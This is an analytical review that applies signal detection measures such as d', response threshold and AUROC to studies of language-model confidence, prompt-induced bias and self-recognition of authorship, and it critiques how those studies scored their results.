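| Model | Accuracy | "d'" (March) | M-ratio (March) | Type 2 AUROC (July) | Information (July) |
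|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 43% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 54% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

Cacioli objects to his own earlier method because an open-ended question has no type 1 decision between two options, and so no d' for the task. The March version derived a d' by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case and confidence as the response. But it derived meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio, the M-ratio, is near 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences reflect how far the two curves depart from equal width. The data fit this explanation, since the M-ratios and the ratio of the curves' widths have a rank correlation of 0.95.

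The "d'" column supports the objection too. If it measured how well a model does the task, it should be highest for Gemma, the most accurate model, but Gemma's value is the lowest. The column instead measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Converting the type 2 AUROCs into d' under the equal-width model gives 1.50 for Mistral and 0.94 for Gemma, close to the published 1.60 and 0.95.

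The new measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information = mutual information of correctness and confidence ÷ entropy of correctness

The new measure is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence fully determines correctness. It doesn't require normal distributions or a two-way choice. The M-ratios and the new measure also give conflicting results for subjects within TriviaQA. Each cell below gives the March M-ratio, then the July information value.

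| Subject | Mistral | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and politics | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.26 | 1.21 / 0.13 |
| Arts and literature | 0.68 / 0.34 | 1.05 / 0.33 | 1.13 / 0.33 | 1.21 / 0.19 |
| Geography | 0.81 / 0.32 | 1.19 / 0.26 | 1.20 / 0.25 | 1.51 / 0.07 |
| Science and technology | 1.07 / 0.29 | 1.20 / 0.24 | 0.79 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.08 |

Cacioli describes the finding about subjects as unchanged, which is true of the general claim that subjects differ, but many of the details have changed. Arts and literature was Mistral's worst subject in March and is now its best, while Gemma's best subject, geography, has become its worst. The March figures are therefore unreliable for deciding where a model's confidence is trustworthy.

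The March version also gave a practical argument for the M-ratio. If each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, Gemma, which has the higher M-ratio, gets 77.4% right and Mistral gets 70.7%. But Gemma is already 17 points more accurate on the full set of questions. Selecting by confidence raises Gemma's accuracy by 17 points and Mistral's by 28, so Mistral's confidence is the more useful of the two, as the July version finds.

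The new measure still does not solve the original problem, because it adjusts for the base rate of right answers but not for how hard the errors are to detect. Mistral makes more mistakes than Gemma, and many may be blatant and have low confidence, while Gemma's may be near misses that are hard for any judge to spot. Cacioli accepts this and therefore does not claim that Mistral is better at monitoring itself. The new measure also ranks these four models in the same order as type 2 AUROC, because it divides by the entropy of correctness, which differs by less than 3% between them.

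Servajean and Servajean defend a wider use of meta-d', arguing that researchers can apply it to open-ended questions by relabelling the answers as correct or incorrect, and that it is preferable to the alternatives wherever it applies. They concede that relabelling may make some of the measure's assumptions untenable, and that some researchers avoid it for that reason. Rahnev's finding that no other measure is clearly better than the M-ratio does not settle the dispute, because calculating the ratio still requires dividing by a separate measure of task performance.

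The objection is stronger for free-response questions. Relabelling produces a value labelled d', but this value is calculated from the same confidence ratings that meta-d' is meant to evaluate. For such questions, type 2 AUROC reported alongside accuracy is more informative than an M-ratio, and comparisons between models are safest when their accuracy is similar. A researcher who needs the M-ratio can instead give the model one right and one plausible wrong answer, then ask it to choose between them and rate its confidence. This gives a real d', but it tests whether the model can recognise an answer rather than produce one.

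## Experiments that try to move the threshold alone

If sensitivity and threshold are separate in language models, researchers should be able to change the threshold without changing sensitivity. Psychologists have long done this with people by changing payoffs and base rates. With language models, researchers have tried changing how randomly the model picks its words, the penalty for one kind of error, the order of the possible answers, and the stated base rate.

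### Payoffs and base rates in human experiments

In a typical experiment, people judge whether a faint stimulus is present. The experimenter can make it present in 80% of trials instead of 20%, or can fine people more for a false alarm than for a miss. The stimuli are the same either way, so d' should not change. The best threshold does change. If right answers earn nothing, it is

best c = (1 ÷ d') × ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

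where p is the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d' of 2 and equal costs, raising the base rate from 20% to 80% moves the best c from 0.69 to −0.69. Hits rise from 62% to 95%, and false alarms from 5% to 38%. At a base rate of 50%, making a false alarm four times as costly as a miss gives a best c of 0.69 again.

People who shift their threshold in this way may answer differently while seeing the stimulus as before. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, observers classified lines as shorter or longer than a reference line, or reproduced each line's length. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, biased both tasks, but base rates and payoffs biased only the classification. Results like this support the usual reading of c as a willingness to give a certain answer.

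### Temperature

To pick its next word, a language model gives every candidate a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, T, divides the scores first:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

If two candidates' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature T = 1, 62% at T = 2 and nearly 100% at T = 0.1. Temperature doesn't change the scores, so it resembles a payoff, which changes how evidence leads to an answer but not the evidence itself.

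Cacioli tested this analogy in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. His preregistered predictions were that AUROC would stay constant to within 0.016 and that c would move steadily with temperature. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. Correct answers were the yes-cases. The evidence was the average log probability of the words in each answer, and Cacioli treated a high value as a confident response. He did not have the models judge their own answers.

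AUROC rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions, by 0.071 to 0.146. The table gives the values on TriviaQA at the lowest and highest temperatures, 0.1 and 2.0.

| Model | AUROC | d_a | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.74 → 0.81 | 1.43 → 1.50 | −2.85 → −2.07 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.62 → 0.76 | 1.86 → 2.15 | −2.88 → −2.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.75 → 0.86 | 1.03 → 1.57 | −2.51 → −1.43 |

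The models' accuracy fell at higher temperatures, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base model. Temperature changes the answer itself and therefore the evidence, whereas changing the payoffs in a human experiment leaves the stimulus the same. A higher temperature rarely changes an answer the model is sure of, but when the model is unsure, it picks less probable words, and the resulting answer is usually wrong and has a low log probability. This spreads out the scores and makes the additional errors easy to tell from right answers.

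Per 1,000 questions, the base model gave 408 wrong answers at the lowest temperature and 664 at the highest. If the 256 additional errors all scored below every right answer and nothing else changed, AUROC would rise from 0.75 to about 0.85, almost the measured value.

It is less clear that sensitivity rose at all in the two instruct models, because their confidence intervals for d_a at the two temperatures overlap. Cacioli computed AUROC after sorting the scores into 20 bins of equal width, which can miss some of the area, as a short rating scale does. He reports that the areas were stable under another binning method. But his follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives areas of 0.83 for Llama instruct and 0.86 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 in the original paper at T = 1. The base model's area is 0.84 in both papers. The follow-up also found that temperature changed how well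 confidence tracks correctness in only one of four models, the base Llama.

The values of c are also hard to interpret. A c of −2.88 means that about 99.8% of the answers, right and wrong alike, lie above the cut-off, which is probably the limit of what the method can register. And c was most lenient at low temperatures, where the analogy implies that responding should be cautious. This is probably because Cacioli took the bin edges from the scores at T = 1 and kept them fixed. At low temperatures, answers consist of more probable words, so more answers score above any fixed cut-off even if no threshold inside the model changes.

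Temperature behaves more like a pure rescaling when a researcher applies it to answers the model has already chosen. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used it this way to calibrate confidence on four-option questions. They say it leaves AUROC unchanged because the confidence values keep their order, but this is guaranteed only with two options. With four, sharpening the probabilities can raise confidence more when the top answer has three weak alternatives than when it has one strong one, so the ranking of questions by confidence can change.

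### Curve widths, calibration error and forced choice

The temperature study also measured how much the two curves differ in width. When both curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for every cut-off gives a straight line, the z-ROC, whose slope is the ratio s in the formula for d_a. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. They ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 for the instruct models at the temperatures he tabulates, and were mostly just under 0.8 for the base model, close to the 0.80 typical of human memory. The scores of right answers are therefore more spread out than those of wrong answers, by a factor of nearly two where the slope is lowest. Cacioli suggests that models' knowledge is very strong for some right answers and marginal for others, whereas errors cluster in between.

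Fitting the two curves directly gives a second estimate of the same ratio. For Mistral at T = 1, this estimate matches the slope, at 0.57. The two methods disagree for Llama instruct, where the direct fit gives 0.88 and the slope is 0.63, and for the base model, where the direct fit gives 1.17 and the slope is 0.78, so the curves are probably not normal. In both Llama models, the slope also rose with temperature on TriviaQA.

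Cacioli's main argument for separating sensitivity from bias compares Llama instruct with Mistral at T = 1. Llama has the lower calibration error (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral has the higher d_a (1.97 against 1.39) and a more lenient c (−2.69 against −2.40). Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and needs only a different threshold, which calibration error would not reveal. The general point is right, but the example is weak because Mistral's d_a falls to between 1.45 and 1.59 when each bin holds the same number of answers, and Llama has the higher AUROC in the same study.

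A forced-choice test did not confirm the sensitivity estimates. On 2,000 questions with four options, Llama instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, Mistral 94.5% and the base model 80.4%, corresponding to d' values of 3.31, 2.85 and 1.91. Cacioli had predicted that d_a and forced-choice d' would agree across five subject areas. The correlations were positive (0.84, 0.82 and 0.46), but none was significant with only five points each, and the two measures differed by 1.9 on average. Scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences between subject areas.

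The two tests also use different wrong answers. Cacioli found that d_a was around 0 in most conditions when he compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of the model's own wrong answer, but between 1.7 and 3.4 when he replaced the model's errors with random wrong answers. As in the foil experiment with Gemma, a model's own errors were the hardest to tell from right answers.

Cacioli also tried system prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers. Neither produced a graded shift in threshold. The cautious prompt made Llama refuse 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%. It moved the threshold, c, by at most 0.11 but lowered sensitivity, d_a, by 0.11 to 0.25.

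### Raising the cost of an error

Servajean and Servajean came closer to a human payoff experiment. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the same three sentence tasks as in their confidence experiment, but the prompt either mentioned no risk or said that giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. Because these are type 1 judgments, the experiment tests whether the threshold can move but doesn't measure the models' self-knowledge.

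In the table, A and B are the two possible answers, and B counts as yes. A negative c therefore means a bias towards answering B.

| Task and model | c, A risky | c, no risk stated | c, B risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment, Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Speech or writing, GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Speech or writing, DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
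| Speech or writing, Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Missing word, GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| Missing word, DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Missing word, Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Almost every shift is away from the risky answer. The two exceptions, Mistral on speech or writing with B risky and DeepSeek on missing words with A risky, are too small to be significant. GPT-5 shifted the most. If its d' on sentiment stays at the 3.2 it reached in the confidence experiment, it would answer B for 99% of the B sentences and 16% of the A sentences when A is risky. When B is risky, those shares would fall to 75% and 0.5%.

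d' stayed about the same in most of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions. It changed clearly in four, by 13% to 41%, and three of those involved GPT-5. Unequal curve widths may explain part of these changes. On missing words, if the B curve were a quarter wider than the A curve, GPT-5's shift from c = −0.03 to c = −1.43 would by itself change d' by about 0.3, or roughly a tenth. The difference in width would have to be much greater to explain the whole 41%. The prompts also described the risk in words, so there is no optimal c to compare with, and the experiment therefore shows only that the models moved their thresholds in a sensible direction.

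Models respond much less to stakes when the cautious option is to give no answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and abstaining left the score unchanged. With a penalty of λ, answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 99% for a penalty of 100. The models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence did not change either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence.

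Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a prompt's wording can affect abstention far more than the stated threshold does. Moon told twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given threshold. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

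The models had information they could have used. Moon also tested a separate rule that recalibrated the model's estimate that its answer was true, using marked answers, and answered only if the result exceeded the threshold. This rule answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at a threshold of 90%. If an answer counts as a yes, c calculated from the published averages rose from about 0.1 to about 1.9 under the rule, but stayed near 1.5 for the models under the "I abstain" format.

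Larger models follow this kind of instruction better, though still not well. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from tests of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, that models use their confidence to follow an instructed threshold. But Moon notes that GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of the questions when told to do so only below 10% confidence. These results may differ from those of the experiment on sentences because a warning about one answer directly indicates which way to lean, whereas a penalty or threshold requires the model to compare its chance of being right with a number. No experiment has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same questions and models.

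### Answer order and a stated share of AI texts

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock asked six models, each before and after post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), whether German texts came from a human or an AI. An answer of "AI" counts as yes. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock varied two things that should affect only the threshold. The prompt listed the two answers in either order, and some prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were by AI.

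| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated AI share, 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the answers | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Adding a sentence that states a 50% share | 0.42 | 0.13 |

All three changes acted mainly on the threshold. Raising the stated share moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly all texts the same answer at either share, so c could not move. The changes in d' had no consistent direction, but the 95% interval excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, more than the four or so expected by chance. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied in both conditions, c shifted reliably every time and d' did so in three.

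Order strongly affected some base models' answers. OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none with the other. Testing only one order would have made this position bias look like a strong lean towards "AI" or "human".

Laubrock also compared the effect of the stated share with the effect it would have on an ideal observer. Raising the share from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds that a text is by AI by 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds for every text. The table shows the average increase observed.

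| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |

Before post-training, every model underused the stated share. Afterwards, all but OLMo 3 Think overused it, and Gemma 3 4B multiplied the odds by about 42,000 instead of 16. Part of the overuse arises because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds to everything, including the differences between texts. Gemma 3 4B's log-odds shift also fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first.

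Post-training also changed sensitivity. Using the same prompt before and after, Laubrock found that d' fell by 0.34 on average and decreased in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B's d' on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Several models ended up with a d' below 0, meaning they tended to judge human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. In chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and many adjectives as signs of AI, although these were more common in the human messages.

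Linear probes on the activations still separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 on chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus from before and after the first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the text itself had no effect on the models' judgments of textbook summaries, but swapping the states at the question after the text transferred the whole difference between versions. At that depth, post-training had changed how the models used the text to answer.

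Post-training can also improve such judgments. Several base models did poorly when asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and post-training fixed this. In one study, training OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles improved its authorship judgments on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing are different.

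### Moving the threshold from inside the model

Dong and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of its prompt. They found a direction associated with a model's own yes and no answers and added it to the activations while the model decided whether to call a tool. Mistral-Small-24B's share of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. They considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so this result does not by itself show that d' is independent of the threshold.

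They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which made the shift permanent. On six benchmarks not used in training, c moved towards acting in every case they scored. On the five benchmarks where they could compute AUROC, it stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value for every model. This is the best evidence so far that a language model's threshold can move while its sensitivity stays the same.

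The shift was partly a preference for a particular word. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "No" meant act, most of the shift on their own test changed sign. Word preference doesn't explain all of it, however, because on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the models trained on steered copies shifted further than models trained only to favour "Yes".

### Whether c measures willingness

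Reading c as a willingness to say yes fits the risk experiments best, because a model gave an answer less often once that answer had visibly become dangerous. In the temperature study, the models never gave yes-or-no answers, so c could only describe where their scores lay relative to the researcher's cut-off. OLMo 2's bias on chat messages came largely from the order of the options. A stated base rate changes what a model should expect, so an observer told that 80% of the texts are by AI may say "AI" more often without being more willing to say it.

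Even in people, a shift in c sometimes involves more than a change in how they answer. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* reports that people reproduced patches with higher contrast when patches were more likely to appear. Punishing misses more than false alarms had a similar effect when the patch was faint or absent. This conflicts with the earlier result for line lengths, so whether base rates and payoffs affect experience may depend on the task. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* offers a possible way to distinguish the cases. The Müller-Lyer illusion affected people's confidence reports more than their decisions, while base rates and payoffs affected their decisions more than their confidence reports.

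Language models allow a more direct check because researchers can read a graded score for every case. A pure change of threshold is equivalent to adding the same amount to every score, so AUROC stays the same. In Laubrock's base models, stating the share of AI texts in the prompt shifted the scores by nearly the same amount for every text. The standard deviation of the shifts was at most 0.33. After post-training it reached 3.14 in some conditions, so the same sentence in the prompt affected some texts far more than others. A single c for such a model averages over cases that moved by very different amounts, and it applies only to the prompt that produced it.

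## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Researchers choose the base rate when they ask a model whether it wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) set it at 10%. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then read all 1,000 texts, one at a time, and said whether it had written each one. The researchers ran the test once with texts of about 100 words and once with texts of about 500.

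A model that always answers no gets 90% right. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none scored above 90.0%. Bai and colleagues conclude that current models consistently fail to recognise their own writing.

### Accuracy and F1 when few texts are the model's own

With a base rate of 10%, the formula for accuracy becomes:

accuracy = 0.9 − share of yes-answers + 0.2 × hit rate

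Accuracy on this test therefore depends mostly on how rarely a model answers yes. Of the six hypothetical models in the table, three cannot recognise their own texts and three can, with a d' of 1.

| Model | d' | c | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | | 90% | 0 |
| Yes at random, half the time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 |
| Always yes | 0 | | 10% | 0.18 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1.5 | 90% | 0.23 |
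| Unbiased | 1 | 0 | 69% | 0.31 |
| Eager | 1 | −1.5 | 24% | 0.20 |

None of the three models with a d' of 1 is more accurate than always answering no. Even with the best threshold, such a model would be only 90.1% accurate. An accuracy below 90% is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot recognise its own writing.

Bai and colleagues also report F1, because it exposes models that score well by answering no. They treat 0.10 as the chance level, which is correct only for a model that answers yes at random to one text in ten. A model that answers yes at random more often can score up to 0.18. All ten models had an F1 below 0.30, as would the cautious and eager models in the table.

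The drop in accuracy on longer texts puzzled Bai and colleagues, since longer texts offer more stylistic clues. A change in the models' threshold for saying yes is enough to explain it. Models with no sensitivity would produce the two averages if they said yes to about 10% of the short texts and 22% of the long ones. Much of the change probably comes from Gemini, the only model that said yes to most of the long texts. The lowest accuracy on those texts, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because a score that low requires saying yes to at least 87% of the texts by other models. That score could account for up to 7.9 of the 9.8 points by which the average fell.

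### Models that deny authorship and models that claim it

Bai and colleagues show the hit and false-alarm rates of individual models only in charts, so d' and c can be bounded but not calculated. Gemini's 11.4% accuracy on long texts amounts to 114 correct verdicts out of 1,000. If it claimed all 100 of its own texts, it correctly rejected 14 of the other 900, and the log-linear correction gives a d' of 0.4. If it missed two of its own, d' is about 0. In both cases, c is below −2.

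DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text. Answering no to nearly everything does not produce high precision, although Bai and colleagues write that it does for these models. If a model said yes to a few texts at random, about one in ten of its yes-answers would be correct. Since no model exceeded 90.0% accuracy, none had more hits than false alarms, so precision was at most 50%. Precision of 50% would be a sign of sensitivity. For example, two hits and two false alarms give a d' of 0.8, but four yes-answers are far too few to rely on.

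In its reasoning about one text, GPT-5 leaned towards answering no because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". This is a strict threshold for saying yes. A model with this threshold will deny writing its own texts even if it finds them somewhat more familiar than other texts, and only graded scores could reveal that difference in familiarity. One line of reasoning is weak evidence of why GPT-5 gave hundreds of answers, but it fits the model's behaviour.

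GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of the texts as its own. If that means 48%, the published limits on accuracy and F1 are consistent with 30 to 86 hits on the short texts, so its d' could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.2, and its c would be fairly close to 0. GLM also seems to have been answering a somewhat different question. When the researchers asked it who it was, it identified itself as Claude half the time, and its reasoning about authorship relied largely on how good the writing was.

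### Choosing among ten names

Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten and asked which one had written each text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both short and long texts, and random guessing would give 10%. A tendency to say yes cannot affect this task, but the answers can still be biased toward certain names. GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses about short texts and 97.7% of those about long ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts.

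In their reasoning about the names on the list, the models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and credited them with the better writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a "not merely X but Y" construction, but Gemini had written the text and used "not merely" more than any other model. GPT-5 also sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name.

Position bias may also have contributed. The published prompt lists the three GPT models first and Claude fourth. If the order never changed, a preference for these four names cannot be distinguished from a preference for the top of the list. Shuffling the list would separate the two.

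Such preferences can hide real sensitivity, because a model that never names itself cannot show that it recognises its own texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, which would look like perfect self-recognition on a test made up only of its own texts. The useful comparison is between the hit rate (how often a model names itself for its own texts) and the false-alarm rate (how often it names itself for others' texts). Both rates are 1 for a model that always names itself.

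A model can't choose an answer by reputation if the options don't name any models. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model alter part of a story, then asked the model that wrote the story which part had changed. Six frontier models did better than chance. However, an altered passage may clash with the text around it, so a careful reader who didn't write the story might also notice the change.

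### Earlier claims of self-recognition

Bai and colleagues present their result as contradicting earlier work, in particular *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). That study reported that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries of news articles from those of humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. It tested the models on both pairs of summaries and single ones. For pairs, the researchers had to average over the two orders because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

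On single summaries, the models had very different thresholds. GPT-4's average probability of answering yes was between 1% and 20% depending on the author, while GPT-3.5's was between 77% and 89% and Llama 2's was about 72% regardless of author. To put these results on the same scale as those for pairs, Panickssery and colleagues divided the score for the model's own summary by the sum of that score and the score for the other summary. This does not fully remove the bias. A model that gives yes a probability of 2% for its own text and 1% for another scores 0.67, while one that gives 99% and 98% scores 0.50, even though the gap in log-odds is the same. With averages between 77% and 89%, GPT-3.5 could hardly exceed 0.54. The finding that only GPT-4 recognised single summaries may therefore be partly due to its low probability of answering yes.

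Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) used a better score for single texts in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They counted how often the probability of "Yes" was higher for the model's own text than for a human text written for the same task. A general lean toward yes or no cancels out, so even a model that answers no to every text can score 100%. The chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% on four collections of texts, which corresponds to a d' between 0.1 and 0.6. The 52% was not significantly above chance. The base version, before post-training, was at chance on all four.

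These scores show some sensitivity, but a model could earn them by telling AI text from human text, without knowing its own style. Telling its own text from that of other AI models is a harder test. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama pairs of texts, it could do this on three of the four collections, but it was using length as a cue because its own texts were often longer. Once the researchers cut all texts to the same length, Llama lost most of this ability.

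Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in Llama's activations that they associate with self-authorship. Whoever wrote the text, adding this direction nearly always made the model claim authorship, and subtracting it nearly always made the model deny authorship. This shows that the direction controls the answer but not that it improves recognition, because adding it raises hits and false alarms together.

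### Does the format explain the disagreement?

Bai and colleagues used single texts, while the two studies that found self-recognition used both single texts and pairs. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested the effect of format directly on 21 models. They scored pairs by the percentage of correct choices over both orders of the texts, and single texts by balanced accuracy.

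The table gives the accuracy they estimate for a model judging its own texts against those of a model ranked equally strong by users' votes on the Arena leaderboard. The middle column gives the balanced accuracy an unbiased model with the same d' would reach on single texts.

| Model | Pairs | Single texts, expected | Single texts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
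| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Average of all models | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the same sensitivity, any forced choice gives higher accuracy than judging single texts, which accounts for about half of the average difference. This effect is not enough to explain the difference for Qwen and Gemini, whose scores on single texts fall almost to chance.

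Those scores may be low because the models are less sensitive without a second text for comparison, or because they give nearly every text the same answer, which also moves balanced accuracy towards 0.5. Qwen could have the same d' of 1.1 in both formats and still score 0.51 on single texts if its c were about 2.4 or −2.4. The hit and false-alarm rates would show how strong the bias was.

Format therefore explains part of the disagreement, and scoring explains more. The two earlier studies compared a model's probabilities for its own text and another, which largely or wholly cancels its bias toward yes or no. Bai and colleagues scored the yes-or-no answers themselves, on a test where nine in ten should be no. A model with weak sensitivity and a strict threshold would succeed under the earlier studies' scoring and fail under Bai and colleagues'.

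Pairs also have a weakness, because a model can pick the better text rather than the one it wrote. St. Amand and colleagues found that models did well against weaker authors and often fell below chance against stronger ones. They also asked which text in each pair was better, and the answers closely tracked those about authorship (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text). *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) likewise found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, which tended to pick the answer they considered best. A model that chooses by quality can distinguish the two texts without recognizing its own, so its d' from pairs may be positive or negative depending on the other author. At equal Arena strength, 21 of 23 model configurations were still above chance, which suggests that quality doesn't explain everything, although Arena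 strength is only a rough guide to the quality of a particular text.

A preference for quality might also explain some scores below chance. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three 8-billion-parameter models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. When the texts were either its own or ChatGPT's, Qwen3 8B was right only 33% of the time. If there were equal numbers of each, always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, so Qwen must have claimed ChatGPT's texts more often than its own. A classifier using Qwen's final-layer activations separated the same two sources with 94% accuracy. This shows that the activations reflect differences between the texts, but the model need not represent either set as its own. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) helps check this by comparing an activation-based classifier with the text's perplexity alone.

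### Preferring one's own answer

Researchers often cite self-recognition as a reason why models acting as judges favour their own answers. Measuring this favouritism requires the equivalent of a false-alarm rate. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a judge still preferred its own answer when that answer was worse than a competitor's. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model.

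On a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 7B's average preference for its own inferior answers was 37.6%. Its preference for other models' inferior answers was only 4.9 percentage points lower. Across four replicated studies, about half of the apparent cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant after this comparison. Most of the apparent self-preference was a general difficulty in judging hard questions.

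### A perfect hit rate

Reporting d' does not guarantee that a study has separated sensitivity from bias. One example is *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026). Reality monitoring is a psychology term for telling what one perceived from what one imagined. The researchers gave six models pairs of words. The model copied the second word in half of the pairs and filled in a blank with its own word in the other half. It then said, in the same reply or a later turn, whether the second word was "internal" (its own) or "external" (given).

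If "internal" counts as yes, all six models had a hit rate of 100% in both versions, but their accuracy on the external words varied widely. These rates give the following values with the log-linear correction and 144 cases of each kind.

| Model and version | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, separate turns | 1.00 | 0.52 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single reply | 1.00 | 0.06 | 4.3 | −0.6 |
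| Llama 3.3 70B, separate turns | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

As in the foil experiment with Gemma, c rises by half of any increase in d' when the hit rate is fixed. The last two columns therefore both express the false-alarm rate, in different units. Gemma may be worse than Llama at telling the two kinds of word apart, or it may just say "internal" more readily. For example, both models could have a d' of 5, with thresholds far enough to the left that neither would be likely to miss an internal word in 144 tries.

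Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that neither measure can distinguish sensitivity from bias in this experiment. But elsewhere in the supplement they attribute the differences between models entirely to the criterion. The data do not support that either, since a perfect hit rate leaves both explanations open.

The hits were also too easy, because a model could look back at the prompt to see whether the second word had been blank. Some of the false alarms are questionable too. Models sometimes replaced a given word with one of their own, as Gemma 3 12B did in 63% of the external cases in the single-reply version. Answering "internal" then counted as an error, although the model had produced the word.

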